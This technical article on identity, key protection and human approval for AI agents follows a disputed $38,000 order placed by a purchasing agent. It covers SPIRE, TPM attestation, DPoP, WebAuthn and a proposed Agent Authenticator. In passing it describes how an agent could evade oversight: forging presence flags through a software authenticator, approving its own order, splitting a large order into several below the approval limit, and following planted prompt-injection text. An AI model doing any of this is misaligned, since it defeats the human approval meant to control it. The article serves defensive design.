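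The recorded replies did not really settle this. Yaroslav Rosomakho, a co-author, told someone who had earlier pushed for a similar draft that this one proposed nothing new and that any missing pieces could be identified. Several others backed the work, including a participant from OpenAI, which has an author on the draft. Richer said he would soon call for adoption.

A coding agent on a laptop often runs under the engineer's own user account, so the user ID doesn't show which of them issued a command. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart in Amazon's cloud logs. Agents usually leave a session number in an environment variable (a setting that a program passes to the programs it starts), as Claude Code and Codex do. The company's identity provider can then add agent and session fields to the login token. Steele notes that this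 works because agents generally don't try to hide. But a program could set or delete the variable, so the number alone is weak evidence if someone has a reason to lie.

The manufacturer's purchasing agent is an easier case. It runs unattended on a server and fits the ordinary meaning of a workload well.

### When the weights change and the name does not

Suppose the manufacturer runs two copies (replicas) of the purchasing agent so that one can take over if the other fails. Both use the same container image and the "parts-buyer" service account. An engineer who wants to try newer weights changes a setting on one replica so that it calls a different inference server. The other replica keeps using the old weights.

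The registration entry above doesn't change. Both replicas are still in the "purchasing" namespace and use the "parts-buyer" service account, so both still receive `spiffe://pumps.example/ns/purchasing/sa/parts-buyer`. Three weeks later, the supplier's log shows that "parts-buyer" placed the $38,000 order, and neither company can tell from the identifier which weights the agent used to choose the parts. The keys may not distinguish the replicas either, because SPIRE's daemon keeps one certificate and key for each registration entry, so two replicas on the same machine get the same ones.

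Adding selectors to the entry helps in some cases.

| Selector | Would it catch the switch? |
|---|---|
| Namespace and service account | No. Both replicas still match. |
| User ID or path of the program | No. |
| Hash of the agent program | No, unless the engineer also changed the program. |
| Image name with a tag such as "stable" | No. Someone can also put a new image under an old tag. |
| Image digest | Only if the image contains the weights or the setting that selects them. |
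| Label with the model's name | Only if someone updates the label. |
| Hash of the weight files, from a custom plug-in | Yes, if the daemon can read the files and the process really loads them. |

The image digest is the most useful of SPIRE's built-in options. If the manufacturer puts the model setting inside the image, the engineer has to build a new image to change it. The new image has a different digest, so it no longer matches the registration entry, and the replica can't obtain a credential until an administrator approves the change. But many operators keep settings outside the image so that they can change them without a rebuild. Even a fixed setting may contain only a server address or a product name. In Case A, someone could load new weights on the inference server while the agent's image stays the same. In Case B, the model's developer could do this without telling the manufacturer.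 No selector on the agent's machine would detect either change.

The custom plug-in has the same limit. It can hash weight files on the agent's own machine, but in Case A the files are on the confidential virtual machine. The manufacturer would have to give the inference server its own identity and measure the weights there.

A simpler precaution is to give the trial replica its own service account and identifier, such as "parts-buyer-trial", so that entries from the two replicas can be told apart in the logs. This relies on the engineer following the procedure, so it helps an honest company find a fault but proves little to a supplier who suspects the company of lying.

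The manufacturer could also put the weights hash in the identifier itself, but then the identifier would change with every model update, and the supplier would have to update its list of permitted customers each time. Kasselman and colleagues want the identifier to remain stable because access decisions and audit records depend on it. Campbell and colleagues allow only one workload identifier per credential, so the manufacturer can't add a second one for the model. It can add the hash to the WIT as a separate field, called a claim. Inside a closed system it may do this freely. For use with outside companies, someone must first register the claim with IANA, which keeps the internet's lists of standard names, and a recipient that doesn't understand the claim must ignore it.

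WIMSE documents differ on whether the two replicas are separate workloads. The group's charter defines a workload as "a running instance of software", so each replica would be its own workload. The abstract of its architecture draft lets a workload consist of "one or more running instances", so both replicas could belong to the same one. Both texts appear in the online listing *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*. The charter also excludes static software identity and supply chain management from the group's work. A hash of weight files is arguably a static software identity, so WIMSE is more likely to carry such a hash than to define what it should cover.

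The question came up again in November, when a joint session of the WIMSE and OAuth groups discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running instance of it. Flanagan, who reported on the session, thinks the two have not always been clearly separated. For the disputed order, the manufacturer needs to identify both, plus the weights version the instance was using.

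### Sub-agents under one credential

The purchasing agent could also act as an orchestrator, which plans the task and starts sub-agents to compare prices, check stock and place the order. If they all use the orchestrator's credential, the supplier sees one identifier and can't tell which of them ordered the bearings.

Whether SPIRE can distinguish them depends on how the manufacturer built them:

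- A sub-agent may be only another series of model calls inside the same process. The operating system sees one process, so SPIRE can issue only the identity that this process qualifies for.
- A sub-agent may be a separate process in the same container. It has the same service account and image, so it would match the entry above and get the same identifier. A selector for the program's path or user ID could separate it.
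- A sub-agent may have its own container and service account. The manufacturer can then register it under its own name, such as "order-placer".

The third design gives the clearest record, but it is slower and takes more work to run, especially if the orchestrator creates sub-agents as it runs. Even with this design, the name "order-placer" does not show who gave the sub-agent its task.

At the July meeting, Karthik Rampalli presented a proposal called PEDIGREE to fill this gap. It adds a layer above workload credentials that handles delegation each time one agent passes work to another. The supplier could then see more than the orchestrator's name. Rampalli also warned that a compromised orchestrator can affect the whole chain.

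Other participants questioned how much of this was new. One asked how agents could share a credential if using it requires proof of possession. Another suggested that existing OAuth methods could prevent the sharing. Proof of possession does stop a sub-agent on another machine from using a copied WIT without the key. But in the most common kind of sharing, the sub-agent runs inside the orchestrator's process, and proof of possession doesn't help because that process can sign the request for it.

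PEDIGREE was an individual proposal in July, and Rampalli was still asking the group about its scope. By September, the mailing list had at least one other draft on delegation through chains of agents. Flanagan asks a more basic question about what the service at the end of the chain needs to know. The supplier may only need to know that the manufacturer authorised the order, while the manufacturer's own investigator would want the whole chain.

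### NIST's demonstration project

NIST may eventually show how these parts work together. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercial products and publishes the designs for others to copy. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the notice for the February concept paper, describes the centre as "interested in launching a project" on software agents. The comment period ended on April 2. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the candidate standards include SPIFFE and SPIRE, OAuth, and the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools.

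The project still seems to be at the planning stage. In August, NIST used the public comments for a blog post about poor identity practices, such as going back to outdated security methods in the rush to adopt agents. Galluzzo spoke in November about the feedback and NIST's next steps. Later versions may also cover external agents, such as the manufacturer's, according to Hogan Lovells.

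## Possession: keys that cannot be copied

A workload identity system gives the purchasing agent a name and a short-lived credential, but the private key behind that credential usually sits in ordinary memory, where an intruder may be able to read it. Many agents have even less protection, because they log in with a long-lived secret from a configuration file.

A non-exportable key never leaves its chip, so it cannot be copied. A signature made with that key shows the supplier that a particular chip took part in the order, but not which program used the chip or which model chose the bearings.

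### How agents hold credentials now

Much of the evidence concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common way to connect agents to tools. An MCP server is a small program that passes an agent's requests to a service such as a database or an online shop, and it usually needs a credential for that service. MCP added OAuth support in March 2025, but Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) notes that some of these services don't support OAuth, so many tools require an API key instead.

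*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study for the security company Astrix, used a language model to analyse the README files of 5,205 public GitHub repositories. About 88% of the servers needed a credential. Some 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens (long-lived keys to a user's account), and 8.5% used OAuth. The language model could not classify the credentials of another 26.4%.

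These figures are rough. About 30% of the repositories did not contain real servers, and the sample favoured popular projects. A README describes how its author expects people to set up a server, which may differ from how a company runs it. Astrix sells credential management and released a tool for this problem alongside the survey.

In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the security company GitGuardian reports 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025. Of these, 2,117 (8.8%) worked when GitGuardian tested them. More may work, because many kinds of secret have no automatic test. The count also leaves out private code, where secrets are more common. Of the internal repositories GitGuardian monitored, 32.2% contained at least one secret, compared with 5.6% of public ones. GitGuardian partly blames official setup guides that tell users to put the key directly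 in the configuration file.

Neither study measures what share of working agents use static keys, and both companies profit from concern about the problem. Still, their methods are independent, and their results suggest that the pump manufacturer's agent could easily have a secret that can be copied.

### The Nx theft

Nx is a tool for building software, with about six million installations a week. In August 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in one of the project's automated GitHub workflows and copied the token that Nx used to publish its packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. On August 26 they used the token to publish infected versions, which stayed available for four hours.

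The token was a bearer credential, so npm accepted it from the attackers just as it did from Nx, and they did not need to break into the release process. In *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' account, Strumpflohner explains that the infected packages lacked the signed record of origin that Nx's own releases carry. The missing record helped the team recognise the packages as fakes, but npm didn't block packages without one.

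The infected versions searched each machine for tokens and keys, sometimes with the help of AI coding tools the victim had installed. They posted what they found in public GitHub repositories under the victims' accounts. GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* (2025) counted 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of these repositories. Its summary treats each repository as a separate developer system, but the number of machines may be somewhat lower because, according to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, some users had several repositories after running the infected package more than once.

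The victims' tokens still worked after they were copied, so most victims had no reason to replace them. GitHub took the repositories down, but Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens were still valid more than a day later. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and the vast majority said they had not known about the leak. Meanwhile, the attackers used the tokens to make private repositories public, with Wiz counting over 6,700 and GitGuardian 10,767.

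Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes one victim that lost much more. Intruders went from one developer's stolen GitHub token to full administrator rights in the company's Amazon cloud account in under 72 hours. They copied stored files and shut down production servers and databases.

Nx has since stopped using npm tokens for publishing. npm now accepts Nx releases based on a trust link with the project's GitHub pipeline, and a person has to approve each one with a second factor.

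### How a Trusted Platform Module works

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security processor, found in most business laptops and many servers. It may be a separate chip or part of the main processor. It creates keys, uses them on request, and keeps a record of the software that the machine started. If the pump manufacturer protects its agent with a TPM, three keys are involved:

- The endorsement key identifies the chip. The chip's maker normally signs a certificate for it, in a format defined by the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EK Credential Profile for TPM Family 2.0* (2026).
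- The attestation key signs statements about the chip's own state and about other keys inside it.
- The agent's signing key signs nonces and orders.

Before the manufacturer's identity server trusts the attestation key, it has to check that the key is inside a genuine chip. The obvious method would be for the endorsement key to sign the attestation key, but endorsement keys generally only decrypt. *Endorsement Keys are (Generally) Decrypt-Only*, a tutorial, mentions Google Cloud's virtual TPMs as an exception, since they have a signing endorsement key as well. The usual method is an encrypted challenge, known as credential activation:

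1. The machine sends the identity server the endorsement key's certificate and the public part of the attestation key.
2. The server checks the chip maker's signature on the certificate.
3. The server picks a random secret *s*. It encrypts *s* to the endorsement key, together with the attestation key's "name", which is a hash of that key's public part and its properties. In simplified form, it sends *c* = Enc(*EK*, *name* ‖ *s*).
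4. The chip decrypts *c* and releases *s* only if it has a key with that exact name loaded.
5. The machine returns *s*, and the server issues a certificate for the attestation key.

The server can do step 3 without a TPM, according to the manual for the command-line tool *tpm2_makecredential*. An attacker who creates an attestation key in software fails at step 4 because the chip does not hold that key. The properties in the name include whether the key can ever leave the chip, so the procedure also confirms that it cannot. The procedure can link other pairs of keys in a TPM too, according to the guide *Credential activation*. The server could therefore check the agent's signing key in the same way, or accept a statement about it signed by the attestation key.

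### Recording what the machine started

The TPM keeps its record in registers that are reset when the machine restarts. Software cannot write a chosen value into one of these registers. It can only extend the register, which means combining the old value with the hash of a new event:

*new* = H(*old* ‖ H(*event*)).

During startup, each piece of software hashes the next piece and extends a register before running it. If a register starts at *r*₀ = 0, the sequence might be:

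```
r1 = H(r0 ‖ H(firmware))
r2 = H(r1 ‖ H(boot loader))
r3 = H(r2 ‖ H(operating system))
```

A real machine spreads these events over several registers. To see the effect with small numbers, suppose the rule were *new* = (7 × *old* + *event*) mod 1000, with event values of 412 for the firmware, 305 for the boot loader and 88 for the operating system.

| | After event 1 | After event 2 | After event 3 |
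|---|---|---|---|
| Expected software | 412 | 189 | 411 |
| Boot loader altered, value now 306 | 412 | 190 | 418 |
| Expected software, last two events swapped | 412 | 972 | 109 |

Changing the boot loader's value by 1 changes the final result, and so does changing the order. An attacker could pick a later event that brings the register back to 411 under this toy rule, but nobody can feasibly find one with a real hash function. An altered boot loader can't erase the evidence, because the firmware has already recorded it. The weak point is the first code that runs, since no earlier software measures it. An attacker who replaces that code can make it record false values for everything that follows.

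To prove the register values to someone else, the machine uses a quote. The verifier sends a nonce *n*, and the TPM returns

*q* = Sign(*AK*, *n* ‖ H(*selected registers*)),

where *AK* is the private attestation key. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce. It then compares the registers with reference values, or recalculates them from a log of events that the machine sends along. The TPM restricts the attestation key so that software can't use it to sign a made-up quote.

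The manufacturer can also **seal** a secret to a register state, so that the TPM releases it only when the registers hold certain values. If someone starts the machine with an altered operating system, the secret stays locked. But once the TPM releases the secret into memory, other software may copy it. For the agent's signing key, it is better to keep the key in the chip and allow its use only when the registers hold the required values.

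Both methods need maintenance because a legitimate operating system update also changes the registers, and the agent loses its key unless the manufacturer approves the new values. The registers also record measurements that software takes mostly at startup. An intruder who takes over a running program later may leave them unchanged, in which case the key still works.

### Whom to trust with the key

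A TPM is one of several places to keep a non-exportable key. "Secure enclave" has two common meanings, so the table lists them separately.

| Device | What it is | Whom the supplier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Physical TPM | A security processor in one machine | The chip's maker |
| Secure enclave in a phone or laptop | A separate processor that holds keys | The device's maker |
| Secure enclave on a server | A protected area that runs chosen code next to the key | The maker of the processor or, in some designs, the cloud company; also the author of the code |
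| Hardware security module (HSM) | A dedicated device that many machines can call over a network | The device's maker and the administrators who decide which programs may use the key |
| Virtual TPM | Software that imitates a TPM for one virtual machine | Usually the cloud company, which runs the software and stores its keys |

In every case the supplier also depends on whoever controls the machine, because that person can usually have the key sign things.

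An HSM makes a key very hard to copy, and one device can serve a whole company. But the agent has to log in before using the key, often with a password or token that the operator keeps in a file. A thief who copies it can request signatures until an administrator cuts off access.

A virtual TPM is software rather than a chip. The cloud company stores its keys as data and normally certifies them itself. The purchasing agent can't read its key from the virtual TPM, but a dishonest employee of the cloud company might be able to. Some confidential virtual machines keep the virtual TPM inside their protected memory, which moves most of the trust from the cloud company to the processor's maker.

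A server enclave has an advantage over a TPM because it can run code that decides when to sign, such as code that first checks each order against a spending limit. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a design for agent logins that has not been built, accordingly ranks environments that isolate both the key and the agent's code highest on a four-level scale, with TPMs second and keys in ordinary software last.

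### Tying an access token to a key

A well-protected key is of limited use if the agent exchanges it for a bearer token. This is normal in OAuth, where the agent authenticates to an authorization server, receives an access token, and sends it with each request.

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which the IETF standardised in 2023, ties the token to a key. Suppose the supplier's API uses it:

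1. When the agent process requests an access token, it signs a short proof with its private key.
2. The authorization server puts a hash of the matching public key into the token.
3. With each order, the agent process sends the token and a new signed proof. The proof covers the web address and type of the request, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
4. The supplier checks the proof's signature and confirms that the key matches the hash in the token. It also checks that the proof is recent and meant for this address.

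A thief who finds the token in a log or a configuration file can't use it without the key. A fake website that receives a proof can't pass it on to the real one, because the proof would contain the wrong address. If the GitHub tokens in the Nx theft had worked only with keys held in hardware, the copies posted online would have been useless, though the malware could still have used the keys while it was running on the victims' machines.

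DPoP doesn't require the key to be kept in hardware, so an operator may store it in a file beside the token, where a thief can take both. Like the basic WIMSE proof token, the DPoP proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, so it would not reveal a changed quantity.

Another weakness is that an intruder with brief access to the agent's machine could have the key sign proofs in advance and use them later from somewhere else. This is possible because a client makes the proof before it sends the request, as *Condition-Bound Keys for Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and DPoP* (Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary, 2026) points out. The supplier can prevent most of this by requiring a fresh nonce in each proof, but DPoP leaves nonces optional.

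OAuth can instead tie a token to the certificate the agent uses for its encrypted connection. The agent then proves possession once per connection, while DPoP requires a proof for every request. For a purchasing agent that keeps a connection open all night, DPoP gives the supplier more recent evidence. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues propose keys that stop working when set conditions no longer hold.

### Theft and misuse

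Hardware stops an attacker from copying a key, but an attacker may not need a copy. Suppose malware runs on the purchasing agent's machine under the agent's user account. It writes an order for $38,000 of bearings and sends the order's hash to the TPM, which signs it. The supplier receives a valid signature from the right key, just as it would if the agent had placed the order.

The supplier can't detect this from the signature because, as Ganesan notes, most desktop operating systems can't attest which process requested it. In Ganesan's design, a separate background program controls the key and signs only for processes it started. An intruder with administrator rights can defeat this software check.

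The Amazon break-in after the Nx theft shows misuse on a larger scale. The victim's GitHub pipeline used a trust link to get temporary credentials from Amazon when it needed them, instead of storing a static key. This is generally safer, but the intruders took control of a GitHub service account and used the same link to get fresh credentials. Google Cloud found that the role they obtained also had far more permissions than it needed. Nx's new publishing arrangement relies on a similar link, so the human approval Nx added is an important part of the fix.

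Hardware protection still helps against misuse. A stolen API key works from anywhere, possibly for years. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested leaked credentials that had worked in 2022 and found that over 64% still did. An attacker who can use a key but not copy it needs continued access to the machine, and loses the key when the owner cuts off that access. Non-exportable keys also narrow an investigation. Three weeks after the disputed order, the manufacturer would know which machine's logs to search. With an API key, it would have to consider everyone who might have read the file.

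### Shared keys and snapshots

Even without an intruder, the supplier can't tell apart 20 replicas that share a key in an HSM. Giving each replica its own key solves this. A TPM can create many keys and certify each one with its attestation key, but the identity server then has to register every key and remove it when its replica stops.

Snapshots cause a different problem. A cloud company can save the memory and disk of a virtual machine and later start several machines from the saved state. What happens to the key depends on where it was:

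- A key in ordinary memory is in the snapshot, so every restored machine has a copy.
- A key in a physical TPM is not in the snapshot. A restored machine can use it only if it runs on the same hardware and has access to the chip.
- A key in a virtual TPM may or may not be copied, depending on whether the cloud company restores the old TPM state or creates a new one.

Copying a software key can also expose it. Two machines restored from one snapshot may at first generate the same "random" numbers. Some common signature schemes use a secret random number for each signature, and if the two machines sign different messages with the same number, anyone who sees both signatures can calculate the private key. Modern software has defences against this, but not every system uses them.

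Ganesan proposes detecting cloned keys with a counter that goes up with every signature. If the supplier receives number 512 twice, two copies of the key are probably in use. The supplier can notice this only after both copies have contacted it, so the first false order could still get through.

A snapshot can also duplicate the agent's state without copying any key. Suppose an administrator restores the purchasing agent from a snapshot taken at 2:10, four minutes before the order. The restored agent has no memory of the order and stock is still low, so it may well order the bearings again. Both orders would have valid signatures from the same hardware key, even though no one had stolen or misused anything.

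### The bearings order in Cases A and B

Suppose that in Case A the agent process runs in an ordinary virtual machine at the cloud company, and its signing key is in a virtual TPM. The supplier can verify that this key signed the order at 2:14, but it has to take the cloud company's word that the key belongs to that virtual machine. If the manufacturer also limited the key to an approved register state, the supplier has some evidence of which operating system the machine started.

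None of this covers the model, which runs on a separate inference server. If an engineer loaded different weights there, the registers on the agent's machine would stay the same and the signature would still be valid. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, make the more general point that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model. The manufacturer could give the inference server its own non-exportable key inside the confidential virtual machine. A signature from that key would identify the machine that served the model, but the supplier would still need a measurement of the weights on it.

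In Case B, the manufacturer can protect the key for the supplier's API in the same way, and the supplier learns the same things about the agent's machine. The model runs on the developer's servers, which may have their own hardware keys. But the developer's API returns only the model's output, so the supplier receives no signature from those servers.

The agent in Case B also needs a credential for the developer's API, typically an API key. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before. A thief who copies the manufacturer's key can't order bearings with it, but can send prompts to the model under the manufacturer's account. That weakens the developer's usage log as evidence. If the manufacturer points to an entry at 2:13 to show that the model recommended the bearings, the supplier can reply that anyone with a copy of the key could have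 sent that prompt.

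## Presence: a live instance and a person at hand

A key stored in a chip signs for both the purchasing agent and any malware on the same machine. Security keys for people deal with this by requiring a touch before signing. An agent can't touch a key, so the supplier needs other evidence that the right copy of the agent is running and, for a large order, that a person agreed to it.

### What the two WebAuthn flags mean

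WebAuthn is the standard behind passkeys, the key pairs that many websites now accept instead of passwords. An authenticator is the security key, phone or program that holds the passkey. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the current version of the standard, distinguishes two checks that an authenticator can make before it signs:

- **User presence** means that somebody interacted with the authenticator, typically by touching it. Anyone's finger will do.
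- **User verification** means that the authenticator also checked a PIN, a password or a biometric.

The authenticator reports both results in one byte of its reply. According to MDN's *Authenticator data*, bit 0 stands for presence and bit 2 for verification. If no other flags are set, a touch alone gives 00000001, and a touch with a PIN gives 00000101. The authenticator then signs

*s* = Sign(*sk*, *A* ‖ H(*C*)),

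where *A* is the authenticator's data, including the flags, and *C* is the browser's data, including the website's address and its random challenge. Nobody can change a flag afterwards without invalidating the signature.

Even a genuine verification flag indicates to the website only that the same user came back, not who that person is. W3C notes that several people may share a device by enrolling their fingerprints or learning its PIN.

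A bigger problem for agents is that the authenticator sets the flags itself, and the standard allows an authenticator to be software on an ordinary computer. Suppose the pump manufacturer's engineer installs one on the purchasing agent's server because the supplier's website accepts only passkeys. If the agent controls that program, it can make the program set the flags to 00000101 and sign the result. The supplier's checks all succeed, though nobody touched anything or entered a PIN. The signature still proves possession of the key, but the flags are no longer evidence that a person was present or verified.

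When the customer registers the passkey, the supplier can ask for an attestation, a signed statement about the kind of authenticator, and accept only kinds that it knows require a touch. Without an attestation, the supplier has no good way to tell a security key from a program that imitates one.

Some companies want agents to use passkeys. In an April announcement from the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, the technology chief of the password manager Dashlane described work on letting agents use them without exposing sensitive data. This would help protect the key, but a website would still need to know how the system handles the presence flag.

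### Is this copy of the agent running now?

If the supplier sends a fresh nonce and gets back a valid signature, somebody is using the agent's key now. The signature doesn't show where the machine is or whether it still runs the software the manufacturer approved.

*Condition-Bounded Credentials for Workload and Agent Identity* (Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary, 2026) proposes a stronger kind of presence. The key stays in hardware and works only while measured conditions hold, for example that the machine runs the approved software with the required security settings. A TPM can enforce some of these conditions through its registers. All three authors work at the security company WinMagic, and the proposal was still an individual IETF draft when they last updated it in July.

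Before accepting the 2:14 order, the supplier would make five checks:

1. **Authority.** A party that the supplier trusts has authorised this credential. Here, the manufacturer's identity server has enrolled the purchasing agent's key.
2. **Instance.** The agent process proves possession of the key in this exchange, while opening the encrypted connection.
3. **Condition.** Evidence shows that the hardware allows use of the key only under the expected policy.
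4. **Freshness.** That evidence is recent enough for the supplier's own rules.
5. **Fail closed.** If any check fails, or if evidence is missing, the supplier refuses the connection or the order.

The second and third checks support each other. If the key works only while the conditions hold, each new signature is evidence that they hold. But the supplier first needs evidence that the key is restricted in this way. If the supplier has only the manufacturer's word for it, Nguyen-Huu and colleagues count the condition as a mere assertion.

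#### Why the draft drops rotation

Workload identity systems usually replace keys often, which Nguyen-Huu and colleagues describe as compensation for a weakness. An intruder can copy a key held in software, so a short lifetime limits how long the copy is useful. They argue that if nobody can copy the key and it stops working when the conditions for its use fail, it no longer needs scheduled replacement to stay safe. A credential could then have no expiry date, which would suit a factory network without a steady connection to the server that issues credentials. The operator would still have to update the agent's name and other details in the credential.

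Kasselman and colleagues take the opposite approach in AIMS, which requires an expiry time on every agent credential and recommends a short one, partly because a short lifetime can replace explicit revocation.

The difference matters when someone elsewhere withdraws the agent's authority. Suppose the manufacturer decides at midnight that the agent may no longer buy bearings. Nothing has changed on the agent's machine, so its key still works. The supplier has to learn of the decision from a separate message, and if that message is late, the 2:14 order may go through. With SPIRE's one-hour certificates, the identity server could refuse the next renewal. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues acknowledge that they need such a message for role changes, quarantines and retired devices.

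Their draft has other limits too:

- A failed condition blocks the next use of the key but doesn't close a connection that is already open. If the agent connected at midnight and its software changed at 1:00, an order at 2:14 could still use the old connection unless the manufacturer limits how long connections last.
- The hardware protects the key, but software observes many of the conditions. An intruder with deep enough control of that software could falsify them.
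- A virtual TPM qualifies only if the cloud company ties it to one virtual machine and prevents anyone from reviving the key from a snapshot.
- The authors don't propose the scheme for programs that run for milliseconds and share a machine's hardware with many others. A hardware signature for every connection would slow them down too much.

The draft suits a purchasing agent that runs for months on one server fairly well, but the agent's manager is harder to accommodate. When an agent runs on its user's own laptop, the draft ties the agent's identity to the user's verified presence there. When the agent runs elsewhere, the user sends a short-lived permission for one request, which works only with that instance's key. Neither arrangement works while the manager is asleep. The draft allows some authorisation in advance, as an exception that operators should minimise. It also leaves other systems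 to show that a human approved a particular order.

### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan proposed the Agent Authenticator in November 2026 to supply that approval. Ganesan has not yet built it, and argues informally that it is secure but has not attempted a formal proof.

The design divides the agent process into two parts. The runtime starts the agent and controls its network connections. The other part acts on the model's output, and the design treats it and every program it starts as untrusted. The authenticator is a separate background program with its own privileges. It holds the keys in secure hardware and decides whether to sign.

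| Key | Who holds it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Approver's key | The manager's own passkey device | Long-lived |
| Authenticator's identity key | The authenticator's secure hardware | The life of the machine or cloud environment |
| Agent's credential key, a separate one for each service | The same hardware | On a local machine, until the mandate expires or someone revokes it; in the cloud, one task |
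| Key for signing the action log | The same hardware | Replaced at intervals |

#### Who names the website

A passkey resists phishing because the browser, rather than the person, identifies the website to the authenticator. In Ganesan's design, the runtime takes the browser's place and reads the address from the live encrypted connection. If planted text leads the model to order from a fake copy of the supplier's website, the runtime passes the fake address to the authenticator, which has no key for it, and the login fails.

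This doesn't help if the planted text is an instruction to order triple quantities from the real supplier. The address is correct, so only the limits on the agent's authority can stop the order.

#### Four assurance levels

A supplier can't be expected to understand every chip maker's evidence, so the authenticator translates it into one of four levels. These levels are unrelated to NIST's levels for human logins.

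| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0 | Keys in ordinary software |
| 1 | Keys in the operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or only a cloud workload identity |
| 2 | Keys in dedicated secure hardware, such as a TPM, but no isolation of the other software on the machine |
| 3 | Keys in a protected environment that also isolates the agent's code, with a measurement of the runtime |

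The supplier could then require level 2 and human approval for any order above $10,000. The purchasing agent's virtual TPM may not count as dedicated hardware.

#### The mandate and its flags

The manager sets the agent's limits in advance by signing a mandate. For the purchasing agent, it might contain:

```
agent key         a hash of the agent's public key
authenticator     the one on the purchasing server, level 2 or higher
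service           orders.supplier.example
allowed actions   order components
needs approval    any order above $5,000
sub-delegation    not allowed
expires           December 31
```

The manager can sign the mandate with an ordinary passkey. The software uses a hash of the mandate in place of a website's usual random challenge, so existing security keys need no changes.

For each login, the authenticator signs a structure that Ganesan calls AgentData. It contains the supplier's address and challenge, the hash of the mandate, the assurance level, a counter and the proposed action. Two flags replace WebAuthn's presence and verification flags:

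- **mb** means that the agent is acting within its mandate.
- **ha** means that a human approved this particular action.

The "mb" flag is the authenticator's own statement, though the supplier can also check the action against its copy of the mandate. The "ha" flag is backed by a separate passkey signature over the hash of the AgentData. A program that sets "ha" by itself would fail because the supplier would find no valid signature from the manager.

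That protection depends on keeping the manager's passkey away from the agent. If the passkey is in a software authenticator on the agent's server, the agent may be able to approve its own order. Ganesan recommends that approvers use passkeys tied to one device. WebAuthn has a flag for passkeys that can be synchronised, but a software authenticator could be written to falsify that flag too. A careful supplier would therefore ask for attestation again.

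### The $38,000 order under this design

Suppose the manager has signed the mandate above, and at 2:14 the model proposes $38,000 of bearings and shaft seals.

1. The untrusted part of the agent asks to place the order.
2. The runtime connects to the supplier and receives a random challenge.
3. The authenticator checks the mandate. The supplier and the action are allowed and the mandate has not expired, but the price is above $5,000.
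4. The authenticator sends a summary of the order to the manager's phone and waits.
5. The manager wakes up at 6:30 and reads it. By then the challenge has probably expired, since W3C advises websites to keep challenges valid for about as long as a login prompt. The runtime fetches a new one, and the authenticator prepares the request again.
6. If the manager approves, the phone asks for a fingerprint and signs the hash of the AgentData. The authenticator sets "ha" and signs too.
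7. The supplier checks both signatures, the challenge, the counter, the mandate and the assurance level. It then issues a short-lived access token tied to the agent's key.

The supplier should also check that the order it receives matches the action the manager approved. Otherwise a compromised agent could get approval for one quantity and order another.

In the original dispute, the manufacturer didn't need the parts, so a manager who looked at the stock figures at 6:30 would probably have refused the order. The authenticator logs refusals as well as approvals. It links each entry to the previous one by a hash and gives the supplier the latest hash with every login, so the manufacturer could not later delete an entry unnoticed.

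If the manager approved the order, the supplier could show that the manager's passkey signed for it that morning, which is much better evidence than a valid API key. The supplier still could not show which model chose the parts, because AgentData has no field for the model or its weights.

An agent with the mandate above could place eight orders of $4,750 each, $38,000 in total, without needing approval for any. A monthly limit would catch this, but enforcing it requires a running total across all orders.

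#### What the manager sees

A person can't read a hash, so the manager relies on the phone to show the order that the hash represents. If malware on the phone shows a $380 order while the passkey signs one for $38,000, the signature is valid even though the manager never approved that amount. W3C warns of a similar trick on websites, in which an attacker places a false interface over the real one to get people to buy things.

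*OASNT* (Thallapelly, 2026) addresses this with a token that uses a key in the phone's hardware to attest that a specific human authorised one specific action on a device whose integrity had been assessed. The paper, dated July 2026, is an individual proposal, like many in this field.

### Approval fatigue

People who get too many approval requests may stop reading them. Ganesan acknowledges this risk and calls for studies of whether users review such prompts carefully, but has not tested the design on anyone.

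If the agent proposed 30 orders a day above the limit, and a proper check of stock and prices took four minutes per order, the manager would spend two hours a day on approvals. Tapping "approve" without reading takes a few seconds and produces an equally valid signature. W3C's definition of user consent includes reading and understanding the prompt, but a touch sensor can only detect that somebody touched it.

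Ganesan's design limits prompts to the actions listed in the mandate and shows exactly what the person is signing. Raising the manager's limit from $5,000 to $20,000 would further reduce prompts, but more mistakes would go through without review. The summary shows only what the agent wants to buy, so the manager has to check the stock system to judge whether the factory needs the bearings. Asking the agent is quicker, but if planted text caused the order, the agent's explanation may come from the same text.

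Careless approval is also a gap in the security analysis, which excludes a person who knowingly approves something harmful but does not address a tired manager who does so unknowingly. Ganesan expects the design would have blocked Shai-Hulud, a worm that stole publishing tokens from software developers and spread through their packages. Part of the reason is that each publication would have needed a developer's approval. The keys would also not have worked on other machines. If a busy developer approved everything, only that restriction on the keys would still protect against the worm.

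### When a click is not authorisation

Many agents ask for approval in their own window, for example with a "Place order" button. Kasselman and colleagues don't accept a click there as authorization by itself. The agent controls the window and could report a click that never happened. In AIMS, the agent has to turn the confirmation into a grant from the authorization server.

One existing protocol for this is Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). The agent asks the authorization server for approval, the server sends a notification to the manager's phone, and the manager answers there.

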